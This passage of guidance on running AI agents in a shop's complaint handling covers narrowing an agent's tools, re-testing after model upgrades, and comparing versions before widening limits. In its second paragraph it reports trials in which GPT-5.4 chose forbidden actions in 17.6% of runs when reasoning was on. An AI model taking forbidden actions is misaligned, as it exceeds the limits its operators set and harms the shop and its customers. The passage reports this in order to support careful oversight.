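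A team can narrow an agent's latitude without replacing it with a script. If the agent investigates well but pays the wrong person, the shop should take away the payment tool and let the agent keep investigating. If a script fails because it is too rigid for complaints that have become more varied, an agent may do better within the same limits.

A model upgrade can be a reason to reconsider in either direction. The new model may no longer need some of the steps that made up for the old one's weaknesses, or may be able to handle cases that used to go to employees. But it can also lose an ability or misread instructions written for its predecessor. Changing a setting can matter too. In a further set of trials by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.4 chose forbidden actions in none of 68 runs with reasoning switched off, but in 17.6% of 68 runs with it on.

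IMDA recommends a formal process for such changes, because small ones can have outsized effects. The shop should keep the old version available, run the new one on the same cases and variations, and compare severe errors and consistency before averages. It can then have the new model write drafts alongside the old system for a few weeks. If the new model does better on complaints about three orders, the shop can let it handle those alone, but has no reason to raise the payment limit at the same time.
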